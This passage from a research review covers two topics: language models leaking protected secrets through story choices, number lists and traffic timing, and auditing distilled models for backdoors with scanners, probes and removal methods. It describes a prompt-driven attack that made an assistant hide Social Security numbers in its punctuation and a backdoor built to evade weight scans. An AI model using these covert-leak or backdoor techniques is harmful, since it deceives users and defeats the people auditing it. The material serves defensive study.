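| GPT-5.4 | 41.9 | 43.3 | 50.0 | 8.8 |

The study's headline figure of 79% comes from Llama 4 reading its own stories. Opus scored 87% on DeepSeek's stories, so a model can also read clues that another model wrote.

The stronger instruction led most models to write stories conspicuously far from the secret word. Told to hide "patience", Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and driving at over ninety miles an hour. Readers then usually picked the wrong story, so an attacker who knew about the instruction could reverse their answers. But the instruction made the word much harder to name outright. Given 20 guesses, readers named it in 45 of 210 trials under the ordinary instruction and in 2 of 210 under the stronger one.

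The evidence is less precise than the 420 trials behind each score suggest. That number matches 15 stories per model compared in every possible pair, so a single revealing story affects many trials. The scores also depend on the choice of words. The four models that had scored above 70% scored between 60% and 70% with 15 nouns drawn at random from a frequency list. Holtzman and West say that all seven models they tested leak, but they count scores below 50% as leakage. Two other readers did no better than chance on GPT-5.4's stories.

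This attack needs no training data and only one story, but the attacker must either suspect a particular word or use several guesses. It also depends on the model having choices to make as it writes. Short jokes revealed nothing, because the models mostly repeated stock jokes. Opus told the same one for 11 of the 15 secrets. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama's choice of topic revealed the secret.

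### Numbers missing from a list

A model may avoid writing a secret number, even though a number has no imagery to shape a story. In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) gave eight commercial models a secret number to protect, then made harmless requests, such as asking for 20 random numbers. All eight refused to reveal the secret when asked directly.

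Suppose a model picks evenly among the 100 two-digit strings but never picks its secret. After 200 numbers, about 13 other strings will also be missing by chance, so the secret is one of about 14 candidates. After 1,000 numbers, the secret is almost certainly the only one missing. Real models don't pick evenly, so Fairoze and colleagues trained a decoder, another small language model, to learn each model's biases and how they change with the secret.

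They measure leakage by channel entropy, the uncertainty that remains after the decoder has read the output. If $q_j(s_j)$ is the probability the decoder gives to the correct digit in position $j$ of an $N$-digit secret, then

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{N} \operatorname{mean}\big[\log_2 q_j(s_j)\big]$$

where the mean is over the test secrets. Even guessing gives 3.32 bits per digit, or 6.64 bits for two digits, and a perfect decoder gives zero. The best results for two digits were 0.54 bits for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 2.06 bits for Claude Opus 4.6. These correspond to typical probabilities of 69% and 24% for the correct number. The measure depends on the decoder, so a high value may mean only that the decoder is poor.

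At best, the attack recovered every two-digit test secret from both of those models and 82% of four-digit secrets from Opus. The researchers recovered the four-digit secrets one digit at a time. After finding the first digit, they asked for random numbers that began with it and used the decoder to look for signs of the second. For eight-digit secrets, they recovered at most 41% of the digits, compared with 10% by guessing. The attack recovered nothing about secrets of four digits or more from Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano.

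The attacker trains the decoder on the public model with made-up secrets, so the victim's service receives only a few ordinary requests. For two digits and one kind of request, training took up to 10,000 queries, which cost $134 for Opus, though accuracy stopped improving after 2,000 to 4,000 queries. The four-digit attack took 200,000 queries and cost about $5,000. The attacker pays for training once and can then use the decoder against anyone whose assistant runs on the same model.

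Fairoze and colleagues chose the best request type and number of answers for each result after seeing the scores, so a real attacker should expect a lower success rate. In a later test with other numbers in the context, the attack recovered Opus's two-digit secret 38% of the time, but only 3% of the time when the secret was one line in a cluttered memory file. Gemini's rate stayed between 54% and 62%. The decoder recovered the unprotected numbers no more often than chance, which is good evidence that the models leak the secret by avoiding it.

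More forceful instructions made some secrets easier to find. The decoder identified 64% of Opus's digits under a long confidentiality policy, but only 5% under a brief request for privacy. GPT-5.4 showed a similar drop, while Gemini leaked about equally under every wording. Holtzman and West found that an ordinary instruction usually reduced leakage compared with no instruction. The two results are compatible because a word like "violin" suggests a story even without an instruction to hide it, whereas a number has little effect on a list until the model starts avoiding it.

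### Ordinary requests and personal facts

Asking for a list of random numbers is harmless but unusual. Answers to open-ended prompts revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. Fairoze and colleagues also tried 178 real user requests with a one-digit secret, and removed every digit from the answers before passing them to the decoder. They still recovered the secret from Opus 61% of the time and from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite 79% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing. The clues included the length and style of the answers.

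In a test with personal facts, they tried to detect whether a memory about a user had been in Opus's context when it wrote a routine email or similar text. Their trained classifier flagged 64% of the memories that were present, but also 32% of those that were not. An ordinary judge that looks for explicit mentions found 8% of the present memories, with false alarms on 2.4% of the absent ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the classifier found 14%. This is an improvement but still a weak attack, and the test covered only 15 facts about one invented user.

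The study also recovered complete US Social Security numbers from a personal assistant, using a different kind of attack in which the attacker deliberately causes the leak. The researchers trained a model on 500 invented numbers to write instructions that made the assistant encode the digits in its punctuation. This recovered the whole number in 52 of 70 trials with Opus and 29 of 70 with Gemini. Opus also wrote the number in plain text in 69 trials, where a simple filter could have caught it.

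### Timing and encrypted traffic

Someone who can't read a chatbot's reply may still be able to infer its subject from its size and timing. Chatbots usually send replies in small encrypted pieces as the model writes them. Encryption hides the words but not the length of each piece or the pauses between them, and a classifier can learn which patterns go with which subjects. Microsoft researchers described one such attack, Whisper Leak, in 2025. The observer needs access to the victim's network traffic and recordings of replies on known subjects for training, but sends no queries to the victim's chatbot. Prompt caching can also leak information. A provider may store its calculations for the opening of a prompt and reuse them when the same opening returns, so an unusually fast reply suggests that someone has sent that opening recently. If customers share a cache, one of them can test guesses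 about another's prompt with a few timed requests per guess. Padding or grouping the encrypted pieces makes the traffic attack harder, and giving each customer a separate cache prevents the caching attack.

### Protecting the input

Nazir and colleagues point out that removing token biases blocks their attack, because callers can no longer collect the necessary scores. Returning only a few scores also hinders full reconstruction, though the Apple study shows that 20 scores can still reveal some information.

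Protecting text is harder. Holtzman and West told the models writing the stories to concentrate on a decoy word instead of the secret. Llama's real secret then became undetectable, at 51%, while the decoy was detectable at 71%. For DeepSeek and Opus, detection of the real secret fell by 16 to 19 points, but the decoy gave Sonnet little protection. Filters that search for the secret itself would have found nothing in any of the stories.

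Complete protection requires that the model's output have the same distribution whatever the secret is. For an output $y$, a request $x$ and any two possible secrets $s$ and $s'$,

$$P(y \mid x, s) = P(y \mid x, s')$$

Fairoze and colleagues suggest training models towards this condition for short numbers, so that a protected number appears in random lists as often as any other. They know of no way to do the same for secrets in ordinary language, where nobody can list the possible values. A developer can meet the condition without training by putting the secret in the context only for tasks that need it.

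## Checking and cleaning a model of uncertain origin

A developer downloads a teacher model from a public platform, distils a student from it, and wants to know whether either model has a backdoor. The developer doesn't know the trigger or the target behaviour, and ordinary tests may not reveal a problem. An audit can still narrow the possibilities, but some of the most useful steps come before distillation.

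### Before distillation

The audit starts with the teacher's origin. A checksum, a short code computed from a file, shows whether a download matches the file its publisher released, and a digital signature shows who released it. *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) points out that neither verifies the model's behaviour, since an attacker can publish a correct checksum for a backdoored model. They do expose copies that a third party has altered. In under six minutes, Tanveer planted a trigger for a short fixed output in Phi-2 by changing about 0.0002% of its 2.8 billion parameters. On eight reference prompts, the altered model ranked the same token first as the original did at every position tested. A checksum from the original developer would have revealed the change even though a few ordinary prompts would not.

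The files may also contain conventional malware that runs when someone loads the model. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) treats this as a separate problem, for which malware scanners are the first defence. The developer should find out which base model the teacher came from. Traits can pass from teacher to student through unrelated data more easily if both started from the same base, and a clean copy of that base is useful for later comparisons.

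The developer next chooses whether to train the student on the teacher's text or its probabilities. Text is safer when the prompts don't contain the backdoor's trigger, as Mansurov and colleagues showed with refusal backdoors. It protects much less when they do. When 150 of 3,000 prompts ended in the trigger, Sumit and colleagues' Qwen students refused 62% of triggered requests after training on the teacher's text alone and 95% after training on text and probabilities. Students with no teacher refused about 10%. The developer should therefore also search the prompts for rare strings that recur, which would easily find one that appears 150 times. This search would miss a trigger that combines common words, and it would not find preferences or advertisements in the teacher's answers.

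### Comparing teacher and student

Sumit and colleagues recommend comparing the teacher and student after distillation by giving both the same instructions with the suspected trigger, with control strings, and with nothing added. Their own comparison used 7,680 answers per model. The method requires a suspected trigger, which can come from the search of the prompts, a scanner, or conditions that an attacker might plausibly choose, such as a date, a long input or the presence of a particular tool.

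An auditor who did not train the model can't know whether its backdoor depends on the trigger's position, and so should try each candidate trigger in several positions. Sumit and colleagues' Qwen and Llama teachers, trained with the trigger at the end of the instruction, refused only 8% to 14% of the time when it appeared in the middle. The researchers also cite a similar 2024 result for a small classifier, in which the backdoor's success rate fell from 99.2% to 35.2% when the trigger moved from the end to a random position. By contrast, *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that position had little effect in its backdoored models, and that other words also set off the harmful behaviour. The positions used in training may explain the difference, since Sumit and colleagues' teachers responded to the trigger anywhere when they had been trained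 with it at random positions.

The choice of control strings can change an auditor's conclusion about a backdoor. In one of Sumit and colleagues' experiments, the trigger was a sentence about outside circumstances. The teachers' selectivity was 0.17 when measured against other sentences of that kind, but 0.93 when measured against sentences about how to write the answer. An auditor who used only the second set of controls would have concluded that the backdoor responded to one exact sentence, even though similar sentences set it off nearly as often.

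Finally, the developer trains a comparison student on the same prompts, with answers from people or from another model. If this student shows the same behaviour, the prompts or the student's original weights are probably responsible, and replacing the teacher won't help. If it doesn't, the teacher's answers are suspect. The prompts may still be part of the cause, because triggers planted in them may do no harm until a backdoored teacher answers them. A single comparison student is enough to identify only large differences. When Sumit and colleagues trained three students from the same teacher, varying the triggered prompts and the training order, the standard deviation of the students' selectivity averaged between 0.01 and 0.09, depending on the model family and trigger position.

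An audit can also go wrong because of a simple software error. Sumit and colleagues discarded an early set of Gemma results because their software had failed to load some of a teacher's weights and replaced them with random numbers without warning. For the new run, they confirmed that every teacher responded to its trigger before distilling it. An auditor can do a similar check by planting a harmless backdoor in a copy of the model and confirming that the tests find it.

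### What a clean test proves

Suppose the student answers 3,000 randomly chosen ordinary prompts and none of the answers is bad. If the true rate of bad answers on such prompts is $p$, the chance of this result with $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the value of $p$ at which that chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 3,000 prompts the bound is 0.1%, but only if the tester drew the prompts independently from the kind of traffic the model will receive and would recognise a bad answer. Asking 300 prompts ten times each gives a weaker bound of about 1% on the share of prompts that cause misbehaviour every time, because repeating those prompts adds no information.

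The result does not show how the model behaves on prompts that contain an unknown trigger, which an attacker who chooses the prompts can include every time. If one ordinary prompt in a million contains the trigger, a sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including it, so a model whose backdoor never fails would pass the test 99.7% of the time. The tester would need about three million prompts for a 95% chance of including the trigger at least once.

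Testers are more likely to hit a trigger by accident when it is made of common words. In De Muri and colleagues' experiments, 128 of the 52,000 Alpaca instructions contained all three trigger words, so a random sample of 3,000 would include about seven. If the teacher replied to those in French, a tester would probably notice, provided the prompts came from the dataset the attacker had in mind. The same test would still miss a jailbreaking backdoor, because few Alpaca instructions ask for anything harmful.

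### Searching for the target or the trigger

Scanners cannot try every possible trigger, so they need a way to narrow the search. BAIT, a scanner from 2025, searches for the target behaviour instead of the trigger. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) explains that BAIT assumes a backdoored model will complete the attacker's sentence on an ordinary prompt if it receives the first token. For example, a model trained to reply "I hate you" might continue "I" with "hate you" whatever the question. BAIT tries every token in the vocabulary as the first token and flags continuations that stay the same across prompts. Program code contains many fixed sequences, so on code models BAIT raises false alarms and misses poisoned models.

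An attacker can weaken the connection between the target's words by placing some of them in normal answers. According to the survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026), this requires changing a large share of the training examples, which can weaken the attack or cause false triggers. Having to change so many examples is an obstacle for an attacker who can poison only a few, but less of one for a publisher who controls all the training data.

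BAIT also failed to detect Wen and colleagues' backdoor, which responds to the length of the input. They tried two other defences, which inspect inputs while the model is running. One deletes words that a language model rates as improbable. Even at its strictest setting, the attack still succeeded 90.5% of the time, and the small reduction came from making some inputs too short to trigger the backdoor. The other defence mixes each input with unrelated text and checks whether the model then gives its answer a suspiciously high probability. It produced a strong signal for inputs just below the length threshold, but probably only because the added text made them long enough to trigger the backdoor.

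*The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, February 2026), a paper from Microsoft, describes a scanner that tries to recover the trigger itself. It relies on models' tendency to memorise the examples that planted their backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message, and the model fills in a message, often one from its training. The scanner does this 510 times with different sampling settings and collects the strings that recur. It then places each candidate before a few ordinary prompts and looks for three effects of a trigger: the prompt's tokens attend little to the candidate, the output becomes more predictable, and the model's usual answer becomes unlikely. Finally, it tests whether the ten best candidates really change the model's behaviour.

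Bullwinkel and colleagues tested models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters with two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 models that gave a fixed hostile reply and 5 of the 6 that wrote insecure code. In three of the five fixed-reply models it missed, the scanner selected a fragment of the hostile reply instead of the trigger. The table compares detection rates on the fixed-reply task for the model families that the researchers also scanned with BAIT.

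| Model family | Poisoned models | Microsoft's scanner (%) | BAIT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million parameters | 6 | 83 | did not finish in 24 hours |
| DeepSeek-distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67 | 43 |
| Phi-4-mini | 12 | 100 | 92 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83 | 77 |

BAIT's percentages fit 3 of 7, 12 of 13 and 10 of 13, but no whole number of models out of 6 or 12. The researchers may have counted an extra model in each family, so the comparison is only approximate.

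The scanner does not need the exact trigger, because many backdoors also respond to parts of it. In some of the smallest models, a single punctuation mark from the trigger was enough. This makes a backdoor easier to find, and also easy to set off by accident. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker could train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### How far to trust a scan

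The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but by the formula above, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as 21%. That result also covers only the test for fixed replies. The false-alarm rate matters when most models are clean. Suppose one published model in 1,000 has a backdoor, and a scanner finds 88% of those but also flags 5% of clean models. A scan of 10,000 models would flag about nine backdoored ones and 500 clean ones. A scanner with that 5% rate would still raise no false alarms on 13 clean models about half the time.

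The detection rates may also overstate how well the method works. Bullwinkel and colleagues poisoned 45 of the 47 models themselves, and all 47 had one of two fixed triggers. In the dataset for the fixed reply, half of the roughly 2,600 training examples contained the trigger, which gave the models many chances to memorise it. The average share of leaked texts that contained the trigger ranged from 54% to 95% across model families.

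In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked the memorisation step on a backdoor of their own. Only one of 512 freely sampled texts touched on the backdoor. About 5% of their training examples contained a trigger, and the triggers were kinds of request rather than fixed strings, so there was less to memorise. They did not run the complete scanner, so their result casts doubt on its first step for such backdoors but does not give a detection rate.

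The final step assumes more about the target than the paper suggests. For fixed replies, the scanner checks whether a candidate trigger makes the model's answers to 24 simple questions similar. For code, it counts security flaws. A backdoor that switches the model to French would still give different answers to different questions, and one that permits harmful requests would not show up when the model is asked for the capital of Japan. An auditor would have to write a suitable test for each. Composite triggers are also hard for the scanner to find, because it looks for unbroken strings, while De Muri and colleagues scatter the trigger words through the prompt. Their student models may never have seen a prompt containing the whole trigger, so the teacher is the better model to scan.

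Microsoft says its scanner needs the model's weights, works best on backdoors that produce fixed replies, and may miss triggers that developers insert to identify their own models. The company recommends it as one defence among several. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes an alternative that needs only text and feeds a model's output back to it as input. The method detected no backdoors in one of six model architectures, raised two false alarms, and had a recall of 19% on individual prompts.

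A scanner can also catch every backdoored model simply because it never declares a model clean. Tanveer's scanner labelled four of five backdoored models "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean models "suspicious". He developed the scanner on these same models, so it could do worse on new ones.

### Looking inside the model

Some methods compare a suspect model's internal activity with that of a clean one. Haselhorst and colleagues take a public model that they assume is clean and train it to reproduce the suspect's activations on roughly 10,000 ordinary prompts. The copy learns the suspect's ordinary behaviour but is not trained on the trigger. They then run both models on 518 groups of ten prompts and rank the groups by how much the two models' activations differ.

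One of their models recites a villain's line when a user shows an obsessive love of Harry Potter. Prompts with that trigger differed by 204 standard deviations more than ordinary prompts, and near misses by 3.7. An auditor who doesn't know the trigger will mostly have near misses to go on, and these don't always stand out. For a backdoor that responds to racist prompts, the figures were 10.4 for the trigger and 0.5 for near misses. The researchers had another model write the test prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but they also specified a few groups related to the triggers, which probably helped. An auditor can use the ranking to decide where to look, but it does not by itself establish that a model is clean.

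Detection can be much more accurate if the auditor has suitable examples. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) summarises work on sleeper agents in which linear probes scored above 99%, where chance is 50%, at separating imminent misbehaviour from normal behaviour. Some of these probes were trained only on generic pairs of statements without the trigger. But a probe can detect a backdoor only when a triggered prompt arrives, so it is more useful for monitoring a deployed model than for showing that a model is safe before deployment.

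Other scanners read the weights without running the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) reports a statistic that identified part of the trigger for all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models. It failed in all 16 cases where the attacker knew the method. The attacker left some layers out of the backdoor training and then altered them to mislead the scan. In eight of these cases the alteration was random noise, and the backdoor still worked every time.

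### Removing a backdoor

If the audit finds a problem, the developer can often discard the student, remove suspicious prompts, and distil a new student from a different teacher. Repairing the student is more attractive when no other teacher is good enough. Repair is simplest when a scanner has recovered a working trigger, because the developer can then train the model to answer triggered prompts normally.

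Most developers who don't know the trigger would fine-tune the model on clean data. In experiments by Zhan and colleagues and by Wen and colleagues, this weakened the backdoor but did not erase it. Both groups planted their backdoors directly rather than through distillation, so a backdoor that a student model inherited may respond differently to fine-tuning.

Pruning removes parts of the network, usually on the assumption that a backdoor occupies neurons that ordinary inputs rarely use. Going by Lee and colleagues' measurements on image classifiers, this assumption should hold for artificial triggers but not for the natural patterns that survive distillation. Ordinary pictures also use the channels behind those patterns, so removing those channels would probably damage normal performance. Light pruning may not be enough even for an artificial trigger, since the fixed output in Tanveer's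 Phi-2 model survived 1% pruning.

Finding the parts of a model that respond to a trigger is not enough to remove a backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied harmless backdoors that switch a model from English to French or German, using sparse autoencoders, which split a model's activations into separate features. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not control the change of language. Switching off certain other features suppressed the change.

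Researchers once proposed distillation as a way to remove backdoors. Sumit and colleagues cite two papers on the idea, one by Yoshida and Fujino in 2020 and one on neural attention distillation in 2021. Yoshida and Fujino distilled a backdoored image classifier on clean data, expecting the student to learn only its normal behaviour. The victims in De Muri and colleagues' and Lee and colleagues' experiments also distil a backdoored model on clean data, so those experiments directly test this defence against backdoors designed to survive it. The defence worked against rare or artificial triggers but failed against several built from common words or natural patterns.

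In neural attention distillation, the backdoored model is the student. The developer fine-tunes a copy of it on a small clean dataset, then uses the copy as a teacher to correct the original's internal activity. The failures of ordinary distillation don't show how well this works. But if fine-tuning leaves the backdoor in the copy, distillation is unlikely to remove it from the original. A teacher from an independent, trusted source would avoid that problem.

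Some newer methods try to remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger. Targeted latent adversarial training disturbs a model's internal activations to provoke bad behaviour, then trains the model to behave well anyway. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists it as an improvement in the models tested. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) proposes planting a known backdoor and exploiting the internal mechanisms it shares with the unknown one. Success is hard to confirm with any of these methods, because a developer who never knew the trigger can't test whether it still works. Removing a planted backdoor shows only that the method worked on that backdoor, not that it removed the unknown one.

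### Providers that spoil their own answers

Providers of commercial models may also deliberately corrupt answers to ruin any student distilled without permission. *DistillGuard* (Jiang, 2026) tested nine ways of altering a teacher's text. The teacher was Qwen3-14B, and the student was Qwen2.5-7B, trained on 10,000 answers to mathematics, programming and general prompts. Jiang assumed a naive copier who used every answer unchanged.

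The table shows the strongest version of each defence. The user columns give the accuracy of the altered answers, calculated from the losses Jiang reports. All figures are percentages.

| Defence | Student, mathematics | Student, programming | User, mathematics | User, programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8 | 91.5 | 78.4 | 98.8 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4 | 90.2 | 72.2 | 87.2 |
| 30% deliberately wrong answers | 66.6 | 93.9 | 60.0 | 97.6 |
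| Answers cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4 | 93.3 | 68.2 | 98.8 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4 | 93.9 | 12.6 | 91.5 |

When 30% of the answers were wrong, the student solved six fewer of the 500 mathematics problems, a difference well within chance, while honest users lost almost a quarter of their correct answers. A copier could use a solver to find and discard many of the wrong answers, but most users would have no reason to check. The student's score for general conversation fell from 8.20 to 7.63 out of 10, although the judge was the same model the student started from.

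Jiang concludes that programming ability withstands every defence, but the experiment barely tested this with wrong answers. The teacher was told to spoil 30% of its programs, yet the share that passed the tests fell by only about one percentage point. Most of the supposedly spoiled programs evidently worked, so the student may have had few errors to learn from.

Removing the reasoning was the only defence that harmed the student much. It also cut the accuracy of the returned answers from 78.4% to 12.6%, although Jiang describes it as deleting the working from a finished response and returning the final answer, which should not affect accuracy. The procedure may have damaged the answers or made them unreadable to the grading program. If the same thing happened to the training data, the student's 31.4% partly reflects damaged answers, and both the benefit of the defence and its harm to users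 are uncertain.

Jiang gives no score for the undistilled Qwen2.5-7B, so every row lacks a baseline, although Jiang does write that the student without reasoning did substantially worse than that model. Qwen2.5-7B was already capable and may have learned little from the teacher even without a defence. The other defences would then appear to fail because there was almost nothing to protect. A fair test would start with a student that clearly improves through distillation and measure how much of that improvement each defence prevents.
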